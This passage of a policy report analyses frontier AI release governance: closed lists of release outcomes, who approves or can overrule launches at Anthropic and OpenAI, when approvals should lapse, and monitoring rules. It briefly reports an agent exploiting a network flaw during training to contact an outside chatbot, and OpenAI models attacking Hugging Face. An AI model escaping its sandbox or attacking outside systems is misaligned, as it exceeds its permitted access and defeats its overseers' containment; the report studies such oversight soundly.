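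| Has the model crossed the threshold? | Are the safeguards for it sufficient? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Release |
| No | No | Release, because this threshold does not require them |
| Yes | Yes | Release in the mode that the reviewers assessed |
| Yes | No | Withhold, and keep the model under the stricter controls |

Under these rules, Astra would have been in the last row on 7 August, because OpenAI could not rule out the capability and had not yet shown that the safeguards were sufficient. It would have moved to the third row on 1 September. A model can cross several thresholds, so reviewers would go through the table once for each risk and follow the strictest outcome.

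The rules still depend on what "sufficient" means, which a list of outcomes cannot define. OpenAI's largest gap was in this definition. A developer could partly close it by promising not to apply a new standard to a release until, say, 30 days after publishing it. That would have delayed Astra by about four weeks and given outsiders time to object to the standard before customers depended on the model.

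### Whether "escalate" solves the problem

Another way to handle a new kind of case is to add "escalate" to the list of outcomes. Reviewers who find that no other outcome fits would send the case to someone with more authority. This is more honest than choosing the closest outcome, and it leaves a record that the list was inadequate.

But escalation by itself only moves the improvised decision to a different person. OpenAI already has a similar process, in which staff can ask the Safety Advisory Group to handle a report urgently if a risk develops rapidly, and the group's chair coordinates an immediate response with the company's leaders. The framework sets no deadline for this and does not limit what they may decide. A developer under pressure to launch could use such a route to get an exception that the ordinary reviewers had no power to grant.

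OpenAI's rule for monitoring alerts is better designed because it specifies who gets the case, how long they have and what happens if they reach no conclusion. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security.

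Even a clear rule may not work as quickly as intended. On 20 September, an agent exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings during a training task and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, staff missed the limit by about two hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

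A release review takes days or weeks, so its escalation rule can allow more time, but it needs the same parts. The model should stay under its current restrictions while the case is open, and those restrictions should continue if the deadline passes. Whoever receives the case should have to choose from the same list of outcomes, or publish an amendment to the list before using a new one. "Escalate" is a useful addition under these limits, but without them it would allow a review to reach outcomes that aren't on the list.

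The Future of Life Institute would go further and have OpenAI notify the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Concerns would then reach someone outside the company who does not gain from the launch. Notification would be most useful in cases like Astra's, where a company has to write a new standard and apply it to its own product within weeks.

Two decisions by one company cannot show whether closed lists work better than open ones. Developers could provide better evidence by publishing a record of every final review, including those that ended in a refusal. Outsiders could then count how often reviewers chose an outcome that wasn't on the list, and check whether those outcomes were stricter or more lenient than the listed ones. If most were stricter, that would suggest reviewers can safely have more freedom. The case for a closed list would be much stronger if the lenient ones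 clustered around competitors' launches.

If reviewers devise a lenient exception in 5% of reviews, an observer needs about 60 records to have a 95% chance of seeing one. At 20 frontier releases a year across the industry, collecting that many records would take three years.

A quicker approach would be an experiment in which researchers give experienced reviewers the same invented file. Half would choose from a closed list of outcomes, and the other half could propose anything. The researchers would also tell some reviewers in each half that a competitor was launching the following week. If that news made the unrestricted reviewers more lenient but had little effect on the others, that result would support using a closed list. The researchers should also include a file that fits none of the listed outcomes, to see whether reviewers with an "escalate" option use it for that file but not for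 ordinary ones.

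## Who should decide, and who should be able to overrule?

A closed list of outcomes does little good if the person choosing from it wants to launch and nobody can stop them. At least five powers matter in a release review: drafting the assessment, recommending an outcome, approving it, being told about it, and reversing it. "Oversight" can mean the power to veto a decision or just receiving a copy of it afterwards, so it helps to ask about each power separately.

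### Who holds which power

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's April 2025 framework. OpenAI announced a rewrite of that framework in August, so the roles in it may change.

| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the assessment | In-house subject experts | Staff who test the model and plan its safeguards |
| Recommend | Colleagues give feedback, and usually trusted outsiders too | Safety Advisory Group |
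| Approve | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in one case the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates |
| Be told | Board and trust, promptly after approval | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports |
| Reverse | No explicit power | Board of directors |
| Change the rules | Board, after consulting the trust | Chief executive or designate, on the advisory group's recommendation |

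OpenAI's chief executive has a lot of power over the people who advise on safety. Leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them, so a member who opposes a launch may depend on the chief executive for another term. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. OpenAI states explicitly that leadership can decide without the group, so that nobody can "filibuster" a release. A launch can therefore go ahead while the group is still arguing. OpenAI's more recent statement that its determinations "may" go to the group does not suggest a stronger role.

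The group does settle some questions itself. It makes the final decision on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework, and it approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. The decision about scope matters because a model that falls outside the framework never gets a formal review under it.

The OpenAI board's power to reverse a decision is stronger than anything in Anthropic's policy, but directors can use it only if they learn of the decision in time. OpenAI gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions, but does not promise to send it every case in which the leaders reject the advisory group's advice. OpenAI could easily improve this by sending the committee those cases before release, since they are the ones where a second look is most useful.

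Anthropic's two approvers also make the final decision on any development or deployment plans that follow from a Risk Report. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" decisions on individual models. Anthropic does not explain what happens if the two approvers disagree, or who can dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can, the officer's approval is a weaker check than it appears.

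The board and the trust are normally only told about release decisions. A board that dislikes a decision can usually replace the chief executive, but directors are unlikely to take such a drastic step over a single release.

There is also a gap in oversight between Risk Reports. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model before the next report is due, it publishes a separate analysis, but its approval and board notification steps apply to Risk Reports. The trust gets regular briefings and might hear about the model that way.

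### When Anthropic's board gets a vote

Anthropic's board and trust must both approve a Risk Report when a marginal risk argument "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that rivals already impose much of the danger. Requiring extra approval here is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find the argument especially tempting, and directors and trustees are further from the launch than the executives.

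The weak point is the word "major". Relying even *partly* on marginal risk can oblige Anthropic to add the comparison with its competitors, but the board has to approve only if the argument plays a major role. Executives could therefore rely on competitors' behaviour in a report, include the comparison, and still conclude that the argument's role was not major. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two ordinary approvers, also makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so may decide whether the board gets a vote.

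Anthropic has solved a similar problem elsewhere in the same document by letting any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust declare a report "significantly redacted". Applying the same rule to marginal risk would let the board and the trust claim their own vote.

### Anthropic's external reviewers

That declaration about redactions can trigger an outside review. Anthropic must get at least one when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions would stop an outside safety researcher from meaningfully judging the report's conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review of any report.

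The rules on who may do the reviewing are fairly strict:

- Reviewers need significant experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including the ways in which those tests mislead.
- They should have reasons to be candid. A team whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies does not qualify.
- The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Neither can the individual reviewers or their managers, who also cannot have close personal relationships with anyone at the company.
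- Anthropic consults the board on the choice and needs the trust's approval.

Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, although Anthropic can divide the sections among several reviewers. They assess the reasoning, state where they disagree and judge whether the public redactions are reasonable. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

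However, the outside reviewers cannot block a decision. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Ordinarily, the executives will have approved the report before the reviewers start. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the trust finish theirs, and may later require this. Until then, a critical review will mostly affect the next decision.

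It is also unclear when the duty begins. The duty depends on a *model* crossing the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's November declaration was based on future models, so the company could reasonably argue that the duty does not apply yet. METR reviewed one section of the August report anyway.

Anthropic has two further checks. About once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not assess whether the decisions were good. Staff can also report breaches anonymously, and if a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Reports and could notice a problem.

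### Offices, people and outcomes

A policy works better if it names an office, such as "chief security officer", rather than a person, because the duty then remains when someone resigns. But the public can hold an office to account only if they know who occupied it at the time. Developers can get both benefits by naming the office in the policy and the person in each decision record. US agencies do something close to this when a new authorising official has to sign personally for a system's risk.

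Anthropic and OpenAI both name offices, though OpenAI weakens this by letting its chief executive designate anyone. Amazon names several. If a model exceeds a critical threshold, the team that tested it must report this to the senior vice president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel, according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. This is a good mixture because only the senior vice president answers for the team that built the model. But the passage doesn't give these officers the power to stop a release.

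Developers also choose whether the same person signs for everything. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, one decision-maker is responsible for every outcome. Anthropic adds approvers when it relies on a particular argument, and METR's template adds them for models that can automate much of AI research. None of the three documents assigns a different reviewer to each outcome.

An outcome-based rule might look like this (the example is invented):

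| Outcome | Who can choose it |
|---|---|
| Delay of up to 14 days | Any one of the head of evaluations, the chief security officer and the chief executive |
| Hosted release | The chief executive and the head of evaluations together |
| Publication of the weights | The same two, plus the board's safety committee |
| Release after an earlier refusal | The board's safety committee, after hearing from the people who refused |

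The number of signatures required rises with the harm a mistake could do. An unnecessary delay costs two weeks of sales, but nobody can take back published weights. If only one person has to sign, a release that could do serious harm is as easy to approve as any other, and a worried employee who is not the signatory can only give advice.

### How companies score on ownership and challenge

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Lily Stelling wrote it with five colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, and firm promises earned more than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored the criteria on governance, and two others checked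 all the scores for consistency.

Two of the criteria are especially relevant here. Risk ownership covers whether someone is clearly responsible for each key risk, and challenge covers whether the company has designated people who can advise management on risky decisions and push back.

| Company | Risk ownership | Challenge to management |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 75% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% |
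| NVIDIA | 50% | 50% |
| Amazon | 25% | 10% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 50% |
| Meta | 10% | 25% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% |
| G42 | 0% | 50% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% |

The median score is 10% in both columns. By contrast, ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for having a protocol for go/no-go decisions. The companies are much better at describing how they decide than at establishing who owns the risk or who can object.

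Several companies have either designated risk owners or a way to challenge their decisions, but are weak on the other. Microsoft delegates risks to designated senior executives but scored 0% for challenge. OpenAI has an advisory group and a board committee but scored only 10% for ownership. NVIDIA is the only company with 50% on both, and it earned its challenge score partly through interviews with engineering teams. These interviews may well reveal risks that managers have missed, but they don't give engineers the power to hold back a launch.

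Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI only 50% for challenge to executive decisions, noting that its leaders can decide without the advisory group. Anthropic got 25% because it asks for feedback at its own discretion and has no standing group to challenge its executives. But it was the only company with a well-documented executive risk officer, a measure on which the median score was 0%.

These numbers measure published promises, so a company with excellent private practices would score badly if it didn't publish them, and one that ignores its own rules could score well. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. The team scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the current rules on approval by the board and the trust. The broad pattern is probably more reliable than the difference between any two companies, since a single step on the scale can be 25 points.

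### The GPT-4 test in India

Even a clear right of approval does little if a launch can go ahead without it. In 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint deployment safety board whose job was to review new models for serious risks before public release. That year, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in India, then confirmed it. By Kokotajlo's account, the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout after it learned of the test.

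The company that ran the test had not built the model, so stricter procedures inside OpenAI might not have made a difference. A developer has to bind its partners too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for reviewing major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the company's policy. Such a contract could forbid a partner from giving outsiders any access to a new model, even in a small test, until there is a signed decision record. Engineers could also make the systems that serve the model run only when that record exists. Someone could still override this check deliberately, but nobody could skip the review by accident or by deciding that a test does not count as a release.

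This single case predates both companies' current rules and is weak evidence of how often this happens. Still, it shows why a policy should specify what physically prevents a release without approval.

### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models and designed ways to contain them. This reportedly happened at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial the next day. A spokesperson said the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial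 Times did not withdraw its story.

As Constantin points out, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The two sides disagree about whether that arrangement still amounts to a preparedness team.

For release decisions, a group's powers matter more than its name. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives the formal powers to the advisory group, the leadership and the board, while the staff who design and run the tests supply the evidence. Splitting up those staff changes who drafts the assessment but not who approves it.

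The change could even help with ownership, which was OpenAI's weak point in the SaferAI scores. If a biological risk turns out to be worse than expected, there is now one obvious person to ask. The danger is that a risk spanning two areas may have no owner. Suppose a model is slightly below the threshold in both biology and cybersecurity, but could break into a laboratory's systems and then help someone misuse the equipment. Each owner could honestly report that the model was below the threshold in their own area.

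OpenAI would presumably reply that Jain sees the whole picture. But her formal power over a release is unclear. In the framework, the leader of the safety organisation helps the advisory group oversee the process but has no stated right to block a launch. Constantin also notes that OpenAI had not previously named the executive to whom this work reports. It did so only after a newspaper claimed that the team no longer existed. If a company printed the name in every decision record, it would be public without such a dispute.

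### One trusted person or several

Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when she and three other directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, only for him to return within days. She objects to relying on one trusted person for safety. In a podcast interview in May 2024, she said that Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it very hard for directors to know how well those processes worked. (A law firm's review for OpenAI had concluded that concerns about product safety were not behind his removal.)

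Her objection holds even for people who doubt her account of Altman. An honest chief executive can still be wrong, come under pressure from investors or be replaced by someone less careful. If one person controls what the others hear, their power to overrule that person is mostly formal. OpenAI's board can reverse a release, but it depends on the executives for much of what it knows about the model.

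The opposing argument is that when many people share responsibility, no one can be held responsible, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. If an advisory group, an executive, a committee and a board have all looked at a release that goes wrong, each can say that they relied on the others. Each may also check less carefully beforehand because they are relying on the others. The US government's system for authorising computer systems avoids this by making one official accept the risk.

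The disagreement depends on how independently the reviewers work, as some invented figures show. Suppose one careful reviewer misses a serious flaw 20% of the time. If two reviewers must both approve and they work independently, both miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But if the second copies the first in 70% of cases, both miss it about 15% of the time (0.2 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2)), which is not much better than one reviewer.

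Sharing the job might also make both reviewers careless. But if one careful reviewer misses 20% of flaws, two independent reviewers are still better unless carelessness more than doubles each one's miss rate, to above about 45%, because 0.45 × 0.45 is roughly 20%. One reviewer copying the other seems the more realistic danger, especially if one works for the other.

Extra approvers also block more safe models. If two approvers each independently refuse 10% of safe models, together they will block 19%. This is a drawback, though a small one if a refusal leads only to a short delay and another review.

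A developer can reconcile the two arguments by separating responsibility for approving a release from the power to object to it. One person signs the approval and answers for it. Several others can each stop the release for a limited time, but must give their reasons in writing and answer for the delay. At least one of them should have a job that the chief executive cannot take away, and all of them should get the test results directly from the testers. This would meet most of Toner's objection without spreading the blame for a bad release across a committee.

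There is hardly any public evidence on whether it would work. The most useful evidence would be a record of how often the person who approves releases overrules the advisers, whether the result is stricter or more lenient, and what later happens with the model. OpenAI already documents the advisory group's decisions and reasoning internally, so it could publish this record fairly easily. If the advisers were never overruled, that would be hard to interpret, because they may recommend only what they expect the leaders to accept.

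Researchers could test the effect of shared responsibility more directly by planting a serious flaw in realistic release files. Some files would go to a single reviewer who knows that they alone will answer for the result, and others to pairs who must both sign. About 65 files in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of missed flaws from 20% to 4%. In some pairs, one reviewer should be the other's boss. If those pairs did no better than single reviewers while the independent pairs did much better, developers would have good reason to focus more on who can fire the reviewers than on how many sign.

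## When should an approval lapse because the evidence is old?

A release approval is based on tests that staff ran on one version of a model with the tools they had at the time. The approval may stand for as long as the product is sold. During that time, the developer may update the model, customers may find better ways to use it, and researchers may discover that the tests missed something.

### Four kinds of trigger

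A developer can use any of four triggers to decide that old evidence needs replacing.

Elapsed time is the easiest expiry condition to check, because it requires only a date. It also covers changes that nobody has noticed. But it ignores how fast models are improving, so a half-year with little progress counts the same as one in which models improved enormously.

**Growth in effective compute** reflects the pace of progress. In version 2.1 of its policy (March 2025), Anthropic treated a new model as having four times the effective compute of an earlier one if its improvement on relevant tasks matched what the earlier model would have gained from four times the training computation. Anthropic planned to track this during the main phase of training, so the measure largely leaves out later improvements. It also stays the same for a released model that the developer doesn't modify.

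A material change to the model or its tools is a more direct reason to test again. But someone has to decide what counts as material, and US agencies have tended to read the similar phrase "significant change" narrowly. The developer may also not know about a tool a customer has built.

**A failed assumption** in the safety argument is the most precise trigger. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a way to use it, borrowed from the safety engineering of self-driving cars. The developer links claims in the safety case to measurements and sets a limit for each measurement. When a measurement passes its limit, software flags the claim and the conclusions that depend on it, and people review that part of the argument. The paper applies this method to a template safety case about cyberattacks.

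Tarn Labs' safety case for Osprey 2, for example, might claim that the testers left out little that customers could add to the model. Tarn could check this every month by running its cyberattack tasks with the best publicly available tools, and flag the claim if the score rose by 10 points. This would catch a debugger published outside Tarn, which Trigger A would miss, but not a tool that a customer kept private or an assumption that nobody at Tarn had written down.

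### How Anthropic lengthened its interval

Anthropic at first allowed no more than three months of post-training improvements to build up between full assessments. In October 2024 it raised this limit to six months. A full assessment was then due when a model reached that limit or had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, whichever came first.

These improvements included better prompting and better agent software, so the six-month limit could apply to a released model that had not changed. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no way to measure the improvements' combined effect, so six months was a guess about how fast evidence goes out of date.

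Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because the three-month schedule had forced staff to prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive ones and better methods. This is plausible, since version 2.1 expected staff to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month, which would take up about a third of the year if repeated every three months.

When Anthropic announced the change, it also admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late. It said that staff had used the extra time to improve the tests and that the risk was minimal. Three days hardly matter on a three-month schedule. The missing elicitation it also admitted was potentially more serious, because a test that fails to bring out a model's abilities is misleading from the day it is run. Both lapses support Anthropic's view that quality matters more than frequency, although the evidence comes from its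 review of its own first year.

Under version 2.1, if a model was only just below a capability threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also allow less than the usual fourfold growth before stricter safeguards were in place. Staff also had to forecast informally whether scores would improve before the next round of tests. Adjusting for a model's distance from the threshold is better than using a single interval for every model, since six-month-old results are much more reassuring for a model far below it.

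Since its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has published Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a stated date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The latest report can therefore be about seven months out of date just before the next one is due, and some of the tests behind it may be older.

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes separate analyses of new releases that are much more capable. It also publishes one within 30 days of a finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These analyses do not cover an unchanged public model that becomes more capable because of better tools, so that model has to wait for the next Risk Report.

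### The rules elsewhere

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set a target of testing models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Microsoft's February 2025 framework called for checks at least every six months to account for post-training improvements and tools.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets no fixed interval for retesting. It requires a review for each new frontier model and for any significant change to how OpenAI offers an existing one, such as allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights. OpenAI also promised to watch for better elicitation techniques and reassess its tests "as needed". Frequent launches may make up for the lack of a fixed interval, but only for the models OpenAI is launching.

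The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) uses both dates and events to determine when a company must update its report on a model. The company must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. Examples include extra tools, further post-training and more computing power for each answer. Better testing methods also count, so a company may have to update its report even if neither the model nor its use has changed.

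For its most capable models on the market, a company must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. OpenAI explains how it applies this rule in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, where some of the wording is looser:

| | EU code | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Send an updated report | Decide whether to update the report |
| No update needed if these are unchanged | Capabilities, propensities (how the model tends to behave) and affordances (what it has access to) | Capabilities, if they have not "materially" changed |
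| No update needed if a more capable model | Will go on the market in less than a month | Is planned for release in less than a month |
| Quick tests between full assessments | Required at suitable trigger points | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |

The difference over affordances matters most. If OpenAI gives a model access to a new tool, the code's exception no longer applies. Under the wording of OpenAI's own document, the company could skip the update if it judged that the model's capabilities had not changed materially. OpenAI could reply that its document is only a public summary and that the code still applies in full.

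Both versions have a gap for older models, because the six-month duty covers only a company's most capable ones. Once a company releases a better model, the previous one may drop out of the schedule while customers go on using it. The company must still react to events, but it doesn't have to check for them by any set date. Anthropic's Risk Reports are better in this respect because they cover every public model.

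### Which rules end an approval

Most of these rules lead to a new test or a new report. The table adds the NIST procedure for comparison.

| Rule | What sets it off | What happens to a model already on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.1 | Fourfold effective compute or six months of post-training improvements | Anthropic tests again; it adds safeguards if it cannot show that the model is far enough below the threshold |
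| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Three to six months since the last report | Anthropic publishes a new Risk Report |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A significant change in deployment | OpenAI reviews the changed deployment |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Six months, or a weakened case for accepting the risk | OpenAI decides whether to update its report, or updates it after a new assessment |
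| EU code | Six months, or a weakened case for accepting the risk | The company assesses the risk again and updates its report |
| NIST | The termination date | The authorisation ends |

None of the rules for AI models in the table ends permission to offer a model just because a date has passed. The code comes closest to an expiry condition by requiring a company that deliberately changes a model to finish the full assessment and the updated report before it puts the change on the market. This is much like Tarn's rule of withholding a new tool until the signatories decide.

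Under version 2.1, Anthropic could withdraw a model only after several other steps. If it could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to treat the threshold as crossed and apply the stricter safeguards. If those were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic set no time limit on these measures. It would replace the model with a less capable one only if they failed too, and it expected this to happen rarely.

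Anthropic also had to reapprove its level 3 safeguards at least once a year, but the policy did not specify what would happen if a year passed without reapproval.

A good argument against automatic expiry is that customers could lose a safe model because testers are ill or a laboratory trial overruns. A company that knows this may renew every approval without much thought, and the expiry date would then achieve little.

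A partial lapse would reduce this problem. Anthropic's list of temporary measures included blocking some answers and switching to a less capable model in one subject. A developer whose biology tests had expired could, for example, send biology requests to an older model and leave everything else running. Customers would lose much less, so the threat to enforce the expiry date would be more credible.

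### How far new models move in six months

The right interval for new models depends on how quickly they improve. If computing power grows fivefold a year and better algorithms contribute another factor of three, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. It then quadruples in ln 4 / ln 15 = 0.51 years, or about six months. If algorithms contribute a factor of six instead, effective compute grows 30-fold a year and quadruples in about five months.

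The table adds the normal pace in Anthropic's example, 9-fold a year, and double that pace, 81-fold.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow fourfold | Time to grow sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 15-fold | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 30-fold | 4.9 months | 6.3 months |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |

These figures assume that growth is smooth and that the gains from computing power and algorithms multiply. In practice, a company trains its largest models in separate runs, so one new model may pass the fourfold mark in a single step. Still, the table shows the main advantage of a compute trigger over a fixed six-month limit. If the pace of progress doubles, the trigger is reached twice as often without anyone amending the policy.

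METR's time horizon measures more directly what a model can do. It is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In January 2026 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while later estimates by others are closer to four months. Over six months, the horizon of new models would grow about fourfold at the faster rate and 2.8-fold at the slower one.

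The cyberattack tier in METR's sample framework begins at a horizon of eight hours. The table shows how low a developer's current horizon would have to be for its next model to stay below eight hours until the next full test. This relies on the strong assumption that horizons for cyberattacks grow at the rates METR estimated for other kinds of task.

| Time until the next full test | Highest current horizon at an 89-day doubling | Highest current horizon at a four-month doubling |
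|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.9 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 6 months | 1.9 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 12 months | 28 minutes | 1 hour |

A developer that moves from a three-month to a six-month interval therefore needs a much larger safety margin. If its best model already has a three-hour horizon, a six-month interval is too long at either rate.

The code already requires companies to estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest risk tier they have reached so far. A company could use this forecast to set its next test date. For example, if it sees a 10% chance of reaching the next tier within four months, it should not wait six months to test again.

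Companies review their rules even less often than their models. The code calls for an assessment of each company's framework at least every 12 months. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it regularly, perhaps every two years. At 15-fold growth a year, effective compute would increase 225-fold in those two years.

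### Drift in a model already on the market

This arithmetic describes new models, so it doesn't measure how fast evidence about a released model goes out of date. If new models have four times the horizon after six months, a model released at the start of that period has not improved by the same amount. Better tools and prompts may have improved it somewhat, or not at all. A developer that applied the growth rate of new models to an old one would probably retest it far too often.

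The software around a model can substantially change its test score. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with two harnesses. A harness is the software that gives the model information and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing which information the model can see as it works.

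The model was the same in both tests, so a reviewer who had seen only the lower score would have badly underestimated what it could do. If the better harness had appeared six months after release, the evidence would have gone out of date without any change to the weights.

But ARC Prize published both scores on the same day, so they show how large a gain is possible, not how quickly such gains arrive. Puzzle scores are also weak evidence about dangerous skills, which may be limited by missing knowledge rather than poor context management. OpenAI had designed the features, so it could have used them in its tests before release. The result supports better elicitation at least as much as it supports an expiry date.

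The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has published results for two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (versions saved at different points in training). The earlier checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated cyberattack, and the later one in 6 of 10.

The two checkpoints have different weights, so this is evidence about a changed model. It suggests that versions with the same name can differ in capability, so an approval should identify the exact version that staff tested. It does not show that a released model becomes more capable when its developer does not change it.

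Ten attempts are also too few to be sure that the later checkpoint was better. If both were equally good, the later one would still have about an 18% chance of coming out at least this far ahead (by Fisher's exact test). Even if the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would need roughly 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

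There is good evidence that a model's measured ability depends on the software around it, but hardly any on how fast a released model's abilities drift. Six months may be a reasonable interval, but nobody has derived it from measurements of drift.

### Frequent quick tests or rare thorough ones

Shorter intervals take more staff time, and companies have resisted them. When the European code was in draft, an industry respondent objected that assessing frameworks every six months would divert safety researchers into writing redundant documents. The final version allows 12 months between assessments. The objection applies more strongly to rewriting a document than to running an automatic test, which may need little human work.

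A quick test can save time only if it covers the right abilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thorough test finds every dangerous new ability. A quick test finds 60% of them and misses the other 40% however often staff repeat it. If abilities appear at random times, the schedules compare as follows:

| Schedule | Average delay before staff find an ability | Abilities never found |
|---|---|---|
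| Thorough test every six months | 3 months | None |
| Quick test every month | Half a month, for those it finds | 40% |
| Both of these together | 1.5 months | None |
| Thorough test every three months | 1.5 months | None |

On these figures, adding a monthly quick test reduces the average delay as much as doubling the number of thorough tests. The combination looks even better if a three-month schedule makes staff rush the thorough tests and miss things, as Anthropic feared. However, 40% of abilities still go unnoticed for an average of three months. If those are the most dangerous abilities, such as skills that appear only in long sessions with several tools, frequent thorough tests are better.

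A quick test is also useless once every new model triggers it, as has largely happened with Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge. The developer then needs a harder quick test or a fixed date for the thorough test.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a similar combination of automated tests and "periodic" deep dives, but OpenAI did not specify the maximum time between deep dives. If an automated test misses an ability and nobody orders a deep dive, the ability could go undetected through several releases.

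The European code has a related weakness. A company does not need to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", so an updated report may contain old results. Reusing results is sensible for a laboratory trial that took months, as long as readers can see when it took place. A developer should put the date of every test in the decision record and set a maximum age for each kind of test. Otherwise it could renew an approval every six months based on the same two-year-old trial.

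### What would settle the interval

The most useful evidence would come from repeatedly testing the same unchanged models. Every three months, a developer or outside tester would give a released model the best tools and prompts then available to the public and run the same private set of dangerous-capability tasks. Because the weights stayed the same, any reliable gain would come from better ways of using the model. Testers would need about 390 independent attempts in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 50%. At least once a year, they should also run a thorough test alongside the quick quarterly one to measure how much the quick one misses.

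If the gains were steady, the developer could calculate when the approval should expire. Osprey 2 started 19 points below Tarn's cyberattack threshold. If unchanged models gained two points a month, Osprey 2 would reach the threshold after nine and a half months, so a six-month expiry date would leave a reasonable margin. At four points a month, it would reach the threshold in less than five months, and a six-month expiry date would be too late.

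Gains may instead come in jumps, like the 17 points that Osprey 2 gained from the coding tool. If such jumps happened at random times, averaging one a year, the chance of at least one would be 39% within six months and 22% within three. Halving the interval would mean jumps were noticed sooner, but staff would still discover them only at the next test. If gains do come this way, Tarn would do better to keep its six-month date and spend the extra effort on testing new public tools as they appear.

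## Which signals after release should reopen the decision?

Even frequent scheduled tests find only what the testers look for. Once a model is released, customers, attackers and outside researchers try things that nobody at the company thought of. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes what a developer can do when these people find something dangerous.

A small change in how a company offers a released model can make it dangerous, even if the model itself stays the same. In one hypothetical case, a company raises the number of prompts that customers can send per hour. Agents built on the model no longer stall a few minutes into each hour, so they become popular. Journalists then discover that someone is using them to destabilise a small country's government. A review of the model alone would have missed this danger, because it came from raising the usage limit.

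### From signal to trigger

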